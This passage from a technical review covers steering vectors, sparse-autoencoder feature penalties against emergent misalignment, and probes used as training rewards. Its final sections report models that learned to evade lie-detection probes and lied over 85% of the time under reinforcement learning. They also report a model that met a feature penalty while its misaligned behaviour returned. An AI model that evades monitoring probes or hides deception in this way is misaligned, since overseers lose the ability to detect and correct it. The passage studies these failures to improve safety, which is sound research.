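| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination vector affected how often the models refused harmful requests much more than how often they hallucinated. The vector may be too broad and include something related to refusal. Alternatively, training on the hallucination data may have weakened refusal, and the steering mostly prevented that damage. On Llama, attacks succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on sycophancy data.

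This side effect was beneficial, but others may not be. Steering against sycophancy on Llama lowered the sycophancy score to 27.9 but raised successful attacks from 8.2% to 11.9%, although a different safety test showed a slight improvement. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small changes may be noise. The models' fluency and general knowledge barely changed in any of these experiments, so a developer who checked only those would have missed even the largest effects.

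### When a concept has several directions

A description based on the texts that activate a feature most can also be wrong about what the feature does on other texts. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) instead test what each feature causes. They make a model misaligned by training it on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, and find the SAE features that changed most. They then strengthen each of these features in the original model to see whether the model starts to misbehave, and reverse the feature's change in the misaligned model to see whether that model stops. Language models grade the results, so no person has to judge a feature.

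They kept 20 features and fine-tuned the original model with an added penalty. For a feature that is stronger in the misaligned model, the penalty is proportional to

$$\max\big(0,\; z - z_{\text{base}}\big)^2,$$

where $z$ is the feature's strength in the model being trained and $z_{\text{base}}$ its strength in the original. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.7, this term is 0.25. If it falls to 0.1, the term is zero. The penalty works in reverse for features that are weaker in the misaligned model.

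Ordinary fine-tuning made 40% of answers to unrelated questions misaligned. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%, and a very strong one reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of answers incoherent. Training only the layers up to the one with the penalty largely avoided the incoherence. Penalizing the same 20 features in six other areas, such as bad legal advice and insecure code, reduced misalignment by 93% on average, while the models still learned nearly all of the intended task. Penalizing random features had no such effect, and choosing features only by how much they had changed worked less well than choosing them by testing.

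*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that results for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features depend on how researchers select the features. In one comparison it describes, giving the model instructions in the prompt scored higher on average than any method that changed its activations.

With more training, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. As the trained model wrote each token, Ustaomeroglu and Qu replaced its activations at the penalized layer with the original model's, and the misaligned answers disappeared. The cause was therefore still present at that layer or before it, but in directions that the 20 features did not cover. The model had satisfied the penalty without losing the behavior, as can happen with sensitivity penalties. They searched again and found more features that could produce misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower.

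### Using a probe as a reward

In the methods above, the person or program marks an internal feature as one that should not count. A developer can also reward a model for answers that a probe rates well. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this at Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, to reduce hallucinations in Google's Gemma-3-12B:

1. Gemma answers questions that call for long factual replies, from a collection of about 20,000.
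2. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picks out the factual claims and checks them by searching the web.
3. Probes learn to predict these verdicts from Gemma's activations.
4. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma can keep, retract or correct it.
5. Other probes, also trained on Gemini's verdicts, score the retraction or correction, and reinforcement learning uses this score, along with checks that the text is readable and on topic.

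The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims, 13 from fixing the claims that the probes flagged, and 35 from leaving the corrections in the text, which reduced false claims in the rest of the answer. With the same monitoring, the original model produced about 31% fewer hallucinations than it did without it, so much of the benefit did not require using the probes as a reward.

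The probes mainly saved money. Computing rewards with them for the first 300 training steps cost about \$3,800, while Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about \$344,000. They also had Gemma grade its own corrections in writing from 1 to 10. The probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than these grades at choosing among 256 attempts at each correction. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its errors that was missing from its written grades.

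The probes learned from labels on claims and corrections, and used what the model already represented to apply those labels more cheaply. Because the labels judged outputs, the probes added no human knowledge about which features matter. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the final results, so an error it made consistently would go unnoticed unless the researchers' manual checks caught it.

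A probe may offer no advantage when the problem is visible in the output. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) trained a small model to prefer less toxic answers, using either an ordinary text classifier or a probe to choose those answers. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 11% with the classifier and to 14% with the probe. This difference is small and comes from one training run, and Wehner and Fritz had not expected the probe to do better. They consider probes more promising for deception, which is harder to recognize from the text.

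### When training defeats the probe

Training against a probe could teach a model to avoid detection while it continues to misbehave, just as training on written reasoning can change the text without changing the behavior. This did not happen in the toxicity experiment. Wehner and Fritz used AUC (where 0.5 is chance) to measure how well probes could still tell toxic answers from harmless ones. Separate probes not used in training scored 0.94 after the model was trained with one probe, and 0.87 after it was trained with the text classifier. Prasad and colleagues also found that their probes worked about equally well on the trained model's activations and on the original's.

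Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that whether a model learns honesty or evasion depends on how it is trained. They used about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one, and trained a probe on 5% of them to detect lies. They then simulated labeling the rest, giving 1 point to a truthful answer, 2 to a lie the probe missed, and −1 to a lie it caught. Labels based on outputs alone would favor deception, since a simulated annotator preferred an unnoticed lie to the truth 73% of the time.

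If the probe catches a share $t$ of all lies, a lie earns an average of

$$2(1-t) - t = 2 - 3t.$$

Telling the truth scores higher on average than lying once the probe catches more than a third of lies, and nearly all of Cundy and Gleave's probes did. But a model can favor lies that the probe tends to miss. If a probe catches 80% of all lies but only 10% of those with a certain wording, lies worded that way earn 1.7 points on average. Cundy and Gleave note that their probe relied partly on the syntax of the answer.

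Reinforcement learning can find wordings that the probe misses because the model tries out its own answers. In some settings, it produced models that evaded the probe and lied more than 85% of the time. It produced honest models when the probe caught enough lies, or when a strong penalty kept the model close to its starting point. DPO, which learns from a fixed set of answers, kept deception below 25% at realistic probe accuracies.

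Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent evasion by having the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which training cannot change. This protection is incomplete. Cundy and Gleave's probe also read the original model's activations, and they used it only to label data, never during reinforcement learning, but the model could still learn to write lies that the probe did not detect. Probe design may also matter. According to Wehner and Fritz, Gupta and Jenner (2025) found that models learned to evade standard linear probes during reinforcement learning, but not probes that use attention, the kind Prasad and colleagues used.
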